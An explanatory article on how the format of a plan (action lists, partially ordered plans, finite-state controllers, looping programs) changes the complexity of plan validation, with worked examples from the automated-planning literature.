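# How the representation of a plan changes the complexity of validating it

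## Planning tasks, plan validation and the complexity classes

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with choosing actions in advance. A planner, usually a computer program, receives a model of a small world, a description of its initial state, and a goal. It returns a plan, which gives instructions for getting from the initial state to the goal. Plan validation, which many papers call plan verification, checks whether an agent in the modelled world could carry out a given plan's actions one after another and reach the goal.

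How hard it is to validate a plan depends on how the plan is written. The simplest form is a list of actions, which is easy to check relative to its length. Planners can also write plans as named subsequences, automata, rules that depend on the current state, or programs with loops, all of which can be far shorter than the lists they represent. Some of these shorter forms are still easy to check, but others are much harder, and no algorithm can correctly validate every program over unbounded domains. Comparing the forms requires an exact definition of a planning task and a scale of difficulty.

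### STRIPS planning tasks

Most of the results concern STRIPS, a notation that goes back to work by Fikes and Nilsson in 1971. A STRIPS planning task has four parts:

- a set of variables, each true or false (a state fixes the value of every variable, so n variables give 2ⁿ states);
- a set of actions, each with a precondition and an effect, both of which assign values to some of the variables;
- a start state;
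- a goal, which fixes the values of some variables and leaves the rest open.

An action is applicable in a state that agrees with its precondition. Executing it sets the variables in its effect to their new values and leaves all others unchanged. A plan is a sequence of actions in which each action is applicable in the state the previous ones produce and the final state agrees with the goal.

Bylander (1994) illustrates this with three blocks in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*. Block C stands on A, while A and B stand on the table, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. The variables are statements such as on(C,A) and clear(C), which means that nothing stands on C. The action that moves C from A to the table requires clear(C) and on(C,A); it makes on(C,Table) and clear(A) true and on(C,A) false. With b blocks, this style of encoding needs b² + b variables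 and b³ − b² actions, so three blocks need 12 variables and 18 actions. A three-action plan solves the task by moving C to the table, then B onto C, then A onto B.

Papers differ on whether every action in a plan must be applicable. In Bylander's definition, an inapplicable action changes nothing, so a sequence containing one can still be a solution. Bäckström and Jonsson (2012), in *Algorithms and Limits for Compact Plan Representations*, require every action in the sequence to be applicable. The choice matters for validation because the same sequence may pass under Bylander's rule and fail under the stricter one. It doesn't affect whether a plan exists, since one can delete the inapplicable actions. The stricter rule applies from here on.

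The definition also makes assumptions about the world. Rintanen (2016), in *Computational Complexity of Automated Planning and Scheduling*, lists them for classical planning: one known start state, deterministic actions, one action at a time, and an environment that changes only through the agent's actions. Under these assumptions, an agent needs only a sequence of actions. If an action can have several outcomes, the right next step may depend on what the agent observes, so plans have to branch. Below, the start state is known and actions are deterministic unless otherwise stated.

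### The validation problem

Complexity theory works with decision problems, which have a yes-or-no answer for each input. In *Macros, Reactive Plans and Compact Representations*, Bäckström, Jonsson and Jonsson (2012) give one definition of plan validation as a decision problem that covers every format representing a single sequence of actions. For a type of plan representation R, the input is a STRIPS task and a text of type R that represents some sequence of actions. The question is whether that sequence is a plan for the task. They measure complexity against the combined size of the task and the text.

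So there is one validation problem for lists, another for macro plans, another for automata, even where all three texts describe the same sequence.

A validator checks a plan only against the task it is given, so "valid" means valid in that model. If a blocks model omits the fact that the robot's gripper cannot lift heavy blocks, a correct validator will approve a plan that fails when the robot tries to lift one. Changing the plan format cannot show whether the model matches the world.

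### A counter with a long plan

A small task from Bäckström and Jonsson shows how far a plan can outgrow its task. It is a binary counter with n bits. The variables are x₁ to xₙ, where x₁ is the lowest bit, and there is one action per bit. Action aₖ requires bits 1 to k − 1 to be true and bit k to be false. It sets bit k to true and the lower bits to false, which is what happens when one adds 1 to a binary number and carries. Let all bits be false at the start and let the goal be that all are true. For n = 3 the plan is

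a₁ a₂ a₁ a₃ a₁ a₂ a₁

and it runs through the states as follows.

| Step | Action | x₃x₂x₁ before | x₃x₂x₁ after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a₁ | 000 | 001 |
| 2 | a₂ | 001 | 010 |
| 3 | a₁ | 010 | 011 |
| 4 | a₃ | 011 | 100 |
| 5 | a₁ | 100 | 101 |
| 6 | a₂ | 101 | 110 |
| 7 | a₁ | 110 | 111 |

In every state before the last, the only applicable action is the one for the lowest bit that is still false. The task therefore has only one plan, which has 2ⁿ − 1 actions. No solvable task with n variables requires a longer plan. A plan with 2ⁿ or more actions must visit some state twice, as Bylander points out, and removing the actions between the two visits leaves a shorter plan.

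### Written size and expanded length

A plan's written size is the number of symbols in its text, and its expanded length is the number of actions an agent carries out when executing it. The written size of a list of actions grows with its expanded length, but a program that prints the same list can be much shorter. The counter plan, for example, is regular enough for a very short text to describe it.

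The task stays small even when the plan is very long. The preconditions and effects of the n actions mention n(n + 1) variables in total, counting repetitions, which is 12 for three bits, 420 for twenty and 2,550 for fifty. The plan has 7 actions for three bits, 1,048,575 for twenty and about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ for fifty. A validator that checked a million actions per second would need about 36 years to check the fifty-bit plan's list of actions.

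That check still counts as polynomial. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most a constant times some fixed power of the size of its input, and here the input includes the list. For a fifty-bit task, the list is 10¹⁵ symbols long, so the check can take thirty-six years and still be within a polynomial bound. Polynomial time therefore doesn't guarantee an answer soon enough to be useful.

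A short program that generates the list can replace it. A validator that runs the program and checks each action as it appears does about the same work as before, but its input may now be only a page long, and the work is exponential in that length. Part of the rise in complexity that comes with shorter plans is due only to this change in input size. The rest arises because a short text lets people pose validation questions about plans too long to write out as lists. The difficulty of these questions depends mainly on whether the validator can reason about the short text directly or has to expand it. Bäckström and Jonsson note that operations on a compact object are often harder than on the object written out, though the compact form sometimes reveals structure that makes them easier.

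Every format is also limited in how much it can compress plans. Bäckström and Jonsson add one variable y to the counter and split each action into two versions, one that makes y true and one that makes it false. The agent can choose either version at each of the 2ⁿ − 1 steps and still reach the goal, so the task has 2 to the power 2ⁿ − 1 different plans, or 128 for a three-bit counter. A text of m bits can distinguish at most 2ᵐ plans, so specifying an arbitrary one takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 bits in any notation. Bäckström and Jonsson also prove that the share of these plans with a text of polynomial size goes to zero as n grows. A task can still have some plan with a short text, as the plain counter does.

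Shortness alone is a poor test of a plan format. Bäckström, Jonsson and Jonsson (2014), in *Automaton Plans*, distinguish three properties: how short the text is, how quickly individual actions can be read from it, and how hard the plan is to verify. In an extreme case they mention, the "plan" consists of the task plus an algorithm that solves it. This text is very short, but reading its first action may require solving the whole task.

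### The complexity classes

A complexity class collects decision problems that need similar resources in the worst case. The following ones matter for plan validation.

- P holds the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time.
- NP holds the problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021) offers jigsaw puzzles and Sudoku as everyday comparisons, since a finished one is easy to check.
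- coNP is the mirror image: every "no" has a short proof. Whether a logical formula is true under all assignments is a coNP question, because a single failing assignment refutes it.
- Π₂ᵖ holds questions of the form "for every x, is there a y such that ...", where x and y have polynomial size and the final condition takes polynomial time to check. Equivalently, it is coNP for a machine that may also consult an oracle, a black box that answers NP questions in one step.
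- PSPACE holds the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. The counter shows how much time a little memory allows: n bits are enough to keep a process going for 2ⁿ − 1 steps.
- EXPSPACE is the same with an exponential amount of memory.
- A problem is undecidable if no algorithm answers every instance correctly in finite time. More memory or a faster machine does not help.

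A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class can be translated into it in polynomial time, so a fast method for that problem would give a fast method for all of them. A hard problem that also belongs to the class is complete for it, which makes it one of the hardest problems in the class.

Each class from P up to EXPSPACE contains the ones before it, except that neither NP nor coNP is known to contain the other. Mathematicians have proved that PSPACE is smaller than EXPSPACE, but not that P is smaller than PSPACE, let alone that P differs from NP. Rintanen therefore calls the classes from NP to PSPACE "presumably intractable" and the higher ones "provably intractable".

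Progress on the lower part has been slow. *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* (2025) proves that any computation of t steps can run in memory of roughly the square root of t, and uses this to show that some problems solvable in memory proportional to n need close to n² steps. Separating P from PSPACE would require a problem in PSPACE for which the number of steps needed outgrows every fixed power of n. In November 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published independent proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, with computer-checkable versions. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) notes that such a proof does not automatically yield P ≠ NP. Anthropic's own documentation said that no human mathematician had checked its proof, according to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*.

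The negative results for plan formats therefore differ in strength. If validation is Π₂ᵖ-complete for some format, it has no polynomial algorithm assuming P ≠ NP, which nearly everyone believes, whereas EXPSPACE-hardness or undecidability rules one out without that assumption.

### Finding a plan

Bylander proved that deciding whether a STRIPS task has a plan is PSPACE-complete. Polynomial memory suffices because the problem can be solved by repeated halving. To decide whether a plan of at most N actions leads from state S to state T, the procedure tries every state as a halfway point and checks whether each half can be done in at most N/2 actions. Since a task with n propositions never needs more than 2ⁿ − 1 actions, about n halvings reduce the problem to single actions. The procedure stores only a few states per level, so its memory grows roughly with n². It may run for a very long time,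 but it never stores the whole plan.

The hardness half of the proof encodes Turing machines as planning tasks. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a fixed table of transitions. Bylander introduces variables for facts such as "symbol x is at position i" and uses three actions to simulate each step of the machine. A plan then exists exactly when the machine accepts its input. The hardness result holds even under severe restrictions, for instance when actions are limited to two positive preconditions and two effects. It does not hold if actions can only make variables true, because then no plan needs more actions than there are variables, and the problem becomes NP-complete.

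Describing the task more briefly raises the complexity class, just as a shorter plan can. *Complexity, Decidability and Undecidability Results for Domain-Independent Planning* (Erol, Nau and Subrahmanian, 1991) studies action schemas such as "move block x from y to z", where one line covers many concrete actions. With schemas, deciding whether a plan exists becomes EXPSPACE-complete. If the language also has function symbols, which can build endless new objects from old ones, the problem becomes undecidable. A search will find a plan if one exists, but may run forever if none does. Rintanen adds that a written-out graph, a set of concrete actions and a set of schemas differ in length but have the same worst-case running time when it is measured against the full graph of states.

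Deciding whether a plan exists is also a different problem from writing one down. Erol and colleagues cite the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs. The length of its shortest plan is quick to compute, but the plan itself is exponentially long.

If every solvable STRIPS task had a plan of polynomial size in some format, and plans in that format could be validated in polynomial time, then plan existence would be in NP, because one could guess a plan and check it. Plan existence is PSPACE-complete, so NP and PSPACE would be the same class. In *Automaton Plans*, Bäckström and colleagues conclude more generally that a format that is easy to verify can express solutions briefly for a narrower range of tasks.

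## Action lists and partially ordered plans, 1971 to 1996

A list of actions, the format of STRIPS plans since 1971, is easy to validate because a validator can simulate it:

1. Set the current state to the start state.
2. Take the next action and compare its precondition with the current state. If any variable disagrees, reject the plan.
3. Otherwise set the variables in the action's effect to their new values and go back to step 2.
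4. At the end of the list, compare the current state with the goal, and accept the plan if they agree.

With n variables and a list of L actions, the validator compares or changes at most 2n values per action and compares at most n more for the goal. It therefore takes at most 2nL + n elementary steps and keeps only one state in memory. Here is the check for the three-bit counter, on the correct plan and on a version with a₂ in place of a₃ at step 4.

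| Step | State x₃x₂x₁ | Correct plan | Altered plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 000 | a₁ needs x₁ = 0: holds | a₁: holds |
| 2 | 001 | a₂ needs x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0: holds | a₂: holds |
| 3 | 010 | a₁ needs x₁ = 0: holds | a₁: holds |
| 4 | 011 | a₃ needs x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1, x₃ = 0: holds | a₂ needs x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0: fails, x₂ is 1 |
| 5 | 100 | a₁ needs x₁ = 0: holds | |
| 6 | 101 | a₂ needs x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0: holds | |
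| 7 | 110 | a₁ needs x₁ = 0: holds | |
| End | 111 | goal 111: holds | |

Validating the correct plan takes eleven comparisons for the preconditions and three for the goal. The altered plan fails at the sixth comparison. If a planner leaves off the last action instead, every precondition holds, but the run ends in state 110 and fails the goal test.

Some planning languages also allow conditional effects, which an action has only if a condition holds when the agent executes it. These add little work when validating a list, because the validator has the whole current state and can check the condition against it. Nebel and Bäckström (1994), in *On the Computational Complexity of Temporal Projection, Planning, and Plan Validation*, note that the result of a given sequence can still be computed in polynomial time with such effects.

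### Validators in use

Most planners read tasks in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which researchers proposed as a common standard in 1998. *VAL* (Howey, Long and Fox, 2004) describes the best-known validator for PDDL. The three researchers built it for the third International Planning Competition, whose entrants produced several thousand plans. When a plan fails, VAL can also report which part of a precondition was not satisfied. In one example from the paper, the action that starts a factory machine has a long precondition and fails only because nobody has switched the machine on. VAL reports that condition, but a person or another program has to find an action that achieves it.

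VAL also accepts actions that take time and change quantities continuously, such as the charge of a battery. Simulating the actions one by one is no longer enough to validate these plans. Howey and colleagues give the example of the condition t⁴ − 3t + 1 > 0, which has to hold for all t between 0 and 3. The expression equals 1 at t = 0 and 73 at t = 3, but it equals −1 at t = 1, so the condition fails. A validator has to find where the function crosses zero, and VAL accepts only functions for which it can do this. The easy check for lists therefore depends on the simple actions of STRIPS as well as on the list format. VAL now also covers PDDL3 and PDDL+, two later extensions of the language (King's College London, *VAL is 'The Automatic Validation Tool For PDDL, including PDDL3 and PDDL+'*).

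Validators can have bugs too, so Abdulaziz and Lammich wrote one with a machine-checked proof of correctness, which they describe in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions* (2018). They used Isabelle/HOL, a program for writing and checking mathematical proofs. Their definition of a valid run has two cases. An empty list of actions leads from a state only to itself. A longer list leads from state M to state M′ if M satisfies the first action's precondition and the rest of the list leads to M′ from the state that action produces. They then wrote a faster implementation and proved that it accepts a plan exactly when the task is well formed and the plan meets the definition. The proof doesn't cover the command-line interface or the parser that reads the files.

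They compared it with VAL and with INVAL, a validator by Patrik Haslum that sacrifices speed to follow the definition of PDDL closely. The planner Fast Downward generated the plans for competition tasks. The table gives the longest running time in three domains where all three validators accepted the same number of plans. Abdulaziz and Lammich give no unit, but the times are presumably in seconds.

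| Domain | Plans accepted | VAL | INVAL | Verified validator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics | 406 | 0.048 | 0.360 | 0.024 |
| Rover | 70 | 0.088 | 0.856 | 0.116 |
| Visitall | 70 | 0.528 | 50.992 | 1.304 |

So Abdulaziz and Lammich's validator lost little speed by being proved correct. VAL crashed on 111 of the competition instances, and further tests revealed a worse fault, which was that it confused different facts. If an action required P(OA, OB), VAL would accept P(O, AOB) instead, because both pairs of names spell OAOB when run together. Abdulaziz and Lammich used this fault to construct invalid plans that VAL approved. They would like to add actions with durations to their own validator, but point out that planning researchers don't agree on what such actions should mean.

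None of this protects against a wrong domain model. Fox, Goldberg and colleagues (2005) report from experience, in *Workshop on Verification and Validation of Model-Based Planning and Scheduling Systems*, that most errors in planning systems are in the domain models.

### One text for many orderings

A partially ordered plan consists of a set of steps and a set of constraints of the form "a before b". An ordering of the plan is any arrangement of all the steps that respects the constraints. A plan with twenty steps and no constraints has 20! orderings, about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, but can be written by listing only the twenty steps. Each ordering contains every step exactly once, so the format does not shorten a long plan such as the counter's. It saves space only when the plan is meant to provide many alternative orderings at once.

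Planners used partially ordered plans mainly to put off decisions about order during search. An agent may also be able to carry out unordered steps in parallel, which saves time.

Validation so far meant checking one sequence. For a partially ordered plan one can ask whether every ordering is executable and reaches the goal, or whether at least one does. Nebel and Bäckström require every ordering to work before they call a plan valid. An agent can then pick any ordering without further checks, whereas a plan with only some working orderings leaves the agent to find one. The cost depends on the question and on the actions:

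| Question | Without conditional effects | With conditional effects |
|---|---|---|
| Does this list work? | polynomial | polynomial |
| Does every ordering work? | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Does some ordering work? | NP-complete | NP-complete |

### Checking every ordering

Chapman (1985), in *Planning for Conjunctive Goals*, presented a partial-order planner called TWEAK together with a proof that it was correct and complete. The journal version of 1987 contains the rule behind it, the modal truth criterion, which concerns what is necessarily true (in every ordering) or possibly true (in some ordering). Kambhampati and Nau (1996), in *On the nature and role of modal truth criteria in planning*, quote the rule and examine it. For steps without open parameters, it says that a fact p necessarily holds just before step s when two conditions are met:

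- p is true at the start, or some step that must come before s makes it true;
- for every step that could come before s and makes p false, there is a step that must come between that one and s and makes p true again.

Researchers call the step that makes p false a clobberer and the one that restores it a white knight.

Suppose two people each prop a door open and later shut it, and the goal is a shut door. Steps a₁ and a₂ prop it open, b₁ and b₂ shut it, and none of them has a precondition. The only constraints are that a₁ comes before b₁ and a₂ before b₂. All six possible orderings end with a step that shuts the door. A validator can establish this without listing them, by checking that each step that threatens the goal must be followed by one that shuts the door: a₁ by b₁, and a₂ by b₂. With ten people there would be about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ orderings, but only ten such pairs to check.

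Kambhampati and Nau credit a plan of this shape to Mark Drummond and use it to show why the white knight matters. Some researchers had proposed a simpler rule that would reject this plan, even though it works in all six orderings. The rule allows no step that makes p false to fall between the step that establishes p and the point where the plan needs p. This plan breaks the rule because a₂ may come after b₁ and a₁ may come after b₂.

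To validate a whole plan, one applies the criterion to every precondition of every step. To include the goal, one adds a final step that does nothing and has the goal as its precondition. The total work is polynomial in the number of steps and conditions. A planner can also use this test to loosen a valid plan, by removing constraints one at a time and restoring any whose removal makes some ordering invalid.

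This reasoning appears circular, because a white knight can restore p only if it is executable, which depends on other steps, whose preconditions depend on further steps. Chapman's proof left this point open, and Nebel and Bäckström settled it by induction on the number of preconditions in the plan. A direct argument shows why passing the test is enough. Suppose every precondition passes but some ordering fails. The first step in that ordering that isn't executable must need some fact p that doesn't hold. All earlier steps took effect as written. If any of them made p false, a white knight restored it between the last one to do so and the failed step. If none did, p was true from the start or an earlier step made it true. Either way p holds, so the ordering cannot fail. Nebel and Bäckström also prove the converse, that a plan in which every ordering is executable passes all the tests.

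### Why predicting consequences is harder

Dean and Boddy had studied a closely related problem, which they called temporal projection, in 1988. It asks whether a fact holds after a given event in some ordering, or in every ordering, of a set of events. They suspected that the problem is easy if each event replaces a single fact with another and only one fact is true at the start. Nebel and Bäckström proved that even in this case it is NP-complete for "some ordering" and coNP-complete for "every ordering".

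Their proof turns a graph into a set of events. A token starts at one node, and each arrow in the graph is an event that moves the token along that arrow if it is at the arrow's tail. If the token is elsewhere, the event happens without effect. In their example the arrows are v→w, v→x, w→x, w→y, x→y and y→z. Two constraints require x→y to happen before v→x and w→y before v→w. Can the token get from v to z? It can, with the ordering

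w→y, v→w, w→x, x→y, v→x, y→z,

in which w→y and v→x have no effect. The constraints stop the token from using both arrows of either pair. In a large graph, finding a route that avoids many such forbidden pairs is NP-complete.

As a plan, this set of events would be invalid because some of its steps are not executable. Projection is harder than validation because it has to track what happens after events fail, while a validator can reject the plan as soon as it establishes that some ordering contains a failure. Splitting a validation problem into smaller ones can therefore make it harder. Deciding whether an individual precondition necessarily holds under Dean and Boddy's definition is coNP-hard, although validating the whole plan takes only polynomial time. When Nebel and Bäckström changed the definition of projection to require executable events, the "every ordering" question became polynomial,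 but the "some ordering" question stayed NP-complete.

### Conditional effects

The step-by-step test can reject valid plans once actions have conditional effects. One example is a plan with four steps and the goal g, which is false at the start. Step s makes x true and step r makes x false, and they can run in either order. Steps u and v follow, also in either order. Step u makes g true if x is true, and step v makes g true if x is false. All four orderings reach the goal, because u achieves g if s comes after r, and v achieves it otherwise. But no single step makes g true in every ordering, so a validator that looks for one will reject the plan. To accept it, the validator has to reason by cases, according to whether s or r comes last.

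The number of cases can grow exponentially. If each of n variables has a pair of unordered steps like s and r, whichever step comes last fixes the variable's value, so the orderings cover all 2ⁿ combinations of values. The plan can then encode a logical formula made of alternatives joined by "or", such as "(x and not y and z) or (y and w and not z)", using one later step per alternative that makes g true if that alternative holds. Every ordering reaches g exactly when the formula is true under all combinations of values, and deciding whether a formula has this property is coNP-complete. Validating the plan is no harder than this, because one failing ordering is enough to refute it, and a validator can simulate that ordering.

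TWEAK could leave a step's parameters open, as in "move block b" with b undecided. Kambhampati and Nau use a similar construction to show that if there are only finitely many objects to choose from, checking that every ordering and every choice works is also coNP-hard, even without conditional effects.

### Checking for one ordering that works

Without conditional effects, checking that at least one ordering of a plan is valid is harder than checking that all of them are. Nebel and Bäckström prove this by translating a standard NP-complete problem, which is to find values for variables that satisfy every clause in a list, such as "x or y" and "not x or y". In the plan, each variable has one token at the start and two steps, "set true" and "set false". Either step uses up the variable's token and ticks off the clauses that this choice satisfies. One further step requires all clauses to be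 ticked and gives every variable its token back. The plan has no ordering constraints.

Each variable has one token before the gate and one after it, so an executable ordering must put one of the variable's two steps on each side of the gate. The steps before the gate assign a value to each variable, and the gate is executable only if those values satisfy every clause. For the two clauses above, the ordering "x true, y true, gate, x false, y false" is executable. In general, finding an executable ordering is as hard as finding values that satisfy every clause. A proposed ordering can be checked in polynomial time by simulating it, so the problem is in NP.

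Chapman had missed this difference between "every" and "some". He wrote that the criterion for possible truth was the same as the one for necessary truth with the two words exchanged. Kambhampati and Nau refute this with an example in which two blocks, A and B, stand on the table. One step puts A on B, the other moves A from B back to the table, and the plan leaves their order open. The only executable ordering ends with A on the table, because the agent cannot take A off B before putting it there. Yet the exchanged criterion implies that A could be on B at the end, because the plan allows the stacking step to come last.

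Their explanation is that if each of two preconditions holds in every ordering, both hold in every ordering, so a validator can test them separately. But if each holds in some ordering, there may be no ordering in which both hold.

### Consequences for planners and validators

Chapman thought his results suggested that efficient general-purpose planning with more expressive actions was impossible. Kambhampati and Nau reply that a planner never has to solve the hard problem, because it needs only one sequence that works. It can generate an arbitrary ordering of its current plan, simulate it, and stop if that ordering reaches the goal. If all orderings work, the one it picked works too. They cite UCPOP, a partial-order planner that handles conditional effects and takes only polynomial time for each step of its search, though the search itself may need very many steps.

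This reply assumes the planner can choose what it writes. A validator that receives a partially ordered plan from elsewhere, and has to certify all its orderings, still faces the coNP-complete problem when actions have conditional effects. It can avoid that problem by accepting fewer plans. Nebel and Bäckström considered requiring each action to have the same conditional effects in every ordering, but found that this is itself NP-hard to check. They get a polynomial test by also requiring that, for each conditional effect that doesn't occur, at least one fact in its condition is false before that step in every ordering. This test never accepts an invalid plan, but it rejects some valid ones, including the four-step plan with s, r, u and v.

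## Plans with loops, 1996 to 2015

An action list or a partially ordered plan fixes in advance how many actions the agent will carry out. That doesn't work if the number depends on something the planner doesn't know. Suppose a robot has to fell a tree, each chop makes the trunk one unit thinner, and the robot can sense only whether the tree is still standing. A plan of three chops fells a tree that is three units thick, but not one that is four units thick. The plan "while the tree is standing, chop" works for any thickness.

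Levesque (1996), in *What Is Planning in the Presence of Sensing?*, treated plans as programs in a small language for robots. He counted a program as a plan if the robot would know from the outset that running it achieves the goal. Belle, in *Analyzing Generalized Planning Under Nondeterminism*, uses the tree example to explain this definition. For every initial state that the robot considers possible, the program has to stop and achieve the goal. If the robot believes that the trunk is between 1 and 10 units thick, a validator can simulate all ten runs. If the trunk could have any thickness, there are infinitely many runs, and the definition gives no procedure for checking them. Levesque wrote the definition in the situation calculus, a first-order logic for describing actions and their effects, which also underlies the agent programming language Golog.

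Loops also let a single plan serve many tasks. *Termination and Correctness Analysis of Cyclic Control* (Srivastava, Immerman and Zilberstein, 2011) gives the example of unloading a truck that holds an unspecified number of objects. No fixed list of actions works for every number of objects, but a loop over the unload action does. Search also tends to get harder as plans get longer, and a loop keeps the plan's written length the same however many objects there are. A generalized plan is one meant to solve every task in a family, whatever the task's size.

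### A loop tested up to a bound

Levesque (2005), in *Planning with Loops*, separated the job of generating such plans from the job of verifying them. One problem for his planner, KPLANNER, has two accumulators that start at zero and an input number k. The agent can add 1 to either accumulator and can test whether an accumulator equals k. The goal is for accumulator 2 to hold 2k − 1. KPLANNER's solution amounts to this:

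1. Add 1 to accumulator 1.
2. While accumulator 1 differs from k, add 1 to accumulator 1 and 2 to accumulator 2.
3. Add 1 to accumulator 2.

For k = 5 the loop runs four times and leaves the values 5 and 8. The last step then gives 9, which is 2 · 5 − 1. The plan is correct for every k ≥ 1, but Srivastava, Immerman and Zilberstein (2012) point out in *Applicability Conditions for Plans with Loops* that KPLANNER can establish this only for a range of values the user supplies.

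Testing the plan on a range of k can miss a failure outside that range. If the loop's test came after each pass instead of before it, the plan would still work for every k from 2 upwards, so tests with k from 2 to 100 would all succeed. But for k = 1, the first pass would raise accumulator 1 to 2, and the loop would never end.

### Why two counters make validation undecidable

No algorithm can validate all plans with loops. The proof relies on the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program eventually stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm solves this problem for every program. If one did, a programmer could write a program that applies the algorithm to its own text and then does the opposite of what the algorithm predicts.

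An abacus program is a very simple kind of program that is still subject to Turing's result. It has a finite number of counters, each of which holds a whole number of any size, zero or more, and it has two kinds of instruction:

- add 1 to a counter and go to a given next instruction;
- if a counter is zero, go to one instruction; otherwise subtract 1 and go to another.

Srivastava and colleagues use the known fact that abacus programs can compute whatever a Turing machine can. Therefore, no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary abacus program stops, even when all the initial values are known.

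Marvin Minsky proved in the 1960s that two counters are enough. With three counters, an abacus program can simulate a Turing machine whose tape holds only zeros and ones. One counter, L, holds the part of the tape to the left of the machine's current position as a binary number, and another, R, holds the rest, each with its lowest digit nearest to that position. If L is 5 and R is 6, and the machine moves one cell to the right, the lowest digit of R, which is 0, passes to L, so R becomes 3 and L becomes 10. Moving along the tape therefore only takes halving, doubling and keeping track of a remainder. The program can double a counter by repeatedly subtracting 1 from it and adding 2 to the third, spare counter, and it can halve one in a similar way.

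The single number 2ᵃ · 3ᵇ · 5ᶜ can then represent all three counters, where a, b and c are their values. For example, the values 1, 2 and 0 become 18. Adding 1 to a doubles the number, and subtracting 1 from b divides it by 3. To test whether c is zero, the program checks whether the number is divisible by 5. It uses a second counter as working space for these multiplications and divisions.

A plan can simulate the program by replacing its instructions with actions that raise and lower two numeric variables. A true-or-false variable, "done", starts false, and only the plan's last action makes it true. If the goal is "done", the plan is valid exactly when the simulated program stops. A validator that was right about every such plan would solve the halting problem.

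The argument requires a plan that can loop and test for zero, and a task with two quantities that can grow without limit. These can be numeric variables, or counts of objects if the agent can keep creating new ones. The argument doesn't require sensing, uncertain effects or an unknown start state. Replacing the loop with a list of actions removes the difficulty, because a list always ends.

### Finite state spaces

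A STRIPS task has finitely many states, so an algorithm can always decide whether a plan with loops is valid for it. *Computing Hierarchical Finite State Controllers with Classical Planning* (Segovia-Aguas, Jiménez and Jonsson, 2018) studies plans in the form of finite-state controllers. A controller has a fixed number of control states. In each one it tests a single variable, and the result determines the next action and the next control state. The paper lists three ways for a controller to fail: an action is not applicable, the run stops in a state where the goal is false, or the run never stops. An action list can fail only in the first two ways.

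A controller with q control states and a task with n variables have q · 2ⁿ combinations of control state and world state. Each step depends only on the current combination, so a run that reaches the same combination twice will repeat forever. A validator can therefore execute the plan for q · 2ⁿ steps and reject it if it is still running. With four control states, this limit is about 4.2 million steps for 20 variables and 4.5 × 10¹⁵ for 50. The validator needs to store only the current combination and the step count, so the problem is in PSPACE.

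Segovia-Aguas and colleagues also let controllers call other controllers, or themselves, with parameters. The stack of unfinished calls could then grow without limit, but validation is still decidable because a call's behaviour depends only on the controller, its arguments and the world state. If the same call starts again in the same world state before the earlier one has ended, it will call itself forever.

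A practical validator has to reason about what a loop does without executing every pass, whether or not the counters have a limit. On a computer with finite memory, validation is decidable in principle because a run that never ends must eventually repeat a state. But two 64-bit counters have 2¹²⁸ combinations of values, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, so a validator can't wait for a repeat.

### Exact conditions for simple loops

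In 2010 Srivastava, Immerman and Zilberstein, in *Computing Applicability Conditions for Plans with Loops*, showed how to compute the conditions under which a plan works for some classes of loops, and they widened the classes in their 2012 paper. They first translate the plan into an abacus program with the same loops. For example, if a truck moves objects one at a time from one place to another, each pass through the loop lowers the number of objects at the first place by one, and the loop ends when that number is zero. The translation keeps such numbers and drops everything else about the objects.

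The next step is to work out how much one pass changes each counter. One of their examples divides a number by 2:

1. If r₁ is zero, leave the loop; otherwise subtract 1 from r₁.
2. If r₁ is zero, leave the loop; otherwise subtract 1 from r₁.
3. Add 1 to r₂ and go back to step 1.

A complete pass lowers r₁ by 2, raises r₂ by 1, and requires r₁ to be at least 2 when it begins. Since every pass changes r₁ by the same amount, all passes meet this requirement if the first and the last do. Before the last of p passes, r₁ has fallen by 2(p − 1), so p complete passes are possible exactly when r₁ is at least 2p at the start. After the last complete pass, the run leaves the loop at step 1 if r₁ is 0 and at step 2 if r₁ is 1.

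| r₁ at the start | Complete passes | Exit | Final r₁ | Final r₂, if it starts at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | step 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 11 | 5 | step 2 | 0 | 5 |
| 2p | p | step 1 | 0 | p |
| 2p + 1 | p | step 2 | 0 | p |

If the goal is for r₂ to end at half the starting value of r₁, the plan is valid exactly when r₁ is even and r₂ is zero at the start. This condition covers infinitely many tasks. For r₁ = 10¹², a validator can check the condition instead of simulating 500 billion passes.

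Srivastava and colleagues prove that the method is exact for every plan whose loops are simple, meaning that each loop is a single cycle with no alternative routes inside it. Computing the conditions for one loop takes time proportional to the loop's length. For a whole plan, the validator works through every route from start to end and combines the conditions of the loops and straight segments along it. There can be exponentially many routes, so the combined condition can be exponentially long.

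### Loops with branches inside

Many useful loops contain branches. Srivastava and colleagues call a loop with branches a simple loop with shortcuts if every path around it passes through a common point. A validator can split such a loop into separate cycles through that point, although the number of cycles can be exponential in the number of branches. The loop is monotone if no counter rises overall in one cycle and falls overall in another.

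When monotone loops have deterministic actions and known initial values, the run can complete at most one cycle each time it reaches the common point, because every branch depends on whether a counter is zero. The validator finds that cycle and calculates how many times it will run. Once the run leaves the cycle, it can't complete it again, because a counter that has become too low only falls further, and one that had to be zero but has risen won't return to zero. The validator therefore rules that cycle out and looks for the next one. With C cycles of at most b branches each, this takes time proportional to C²b, however large the counters are. If the run enters a cycle that lowers no counter, the validator reports that the plan never ends.

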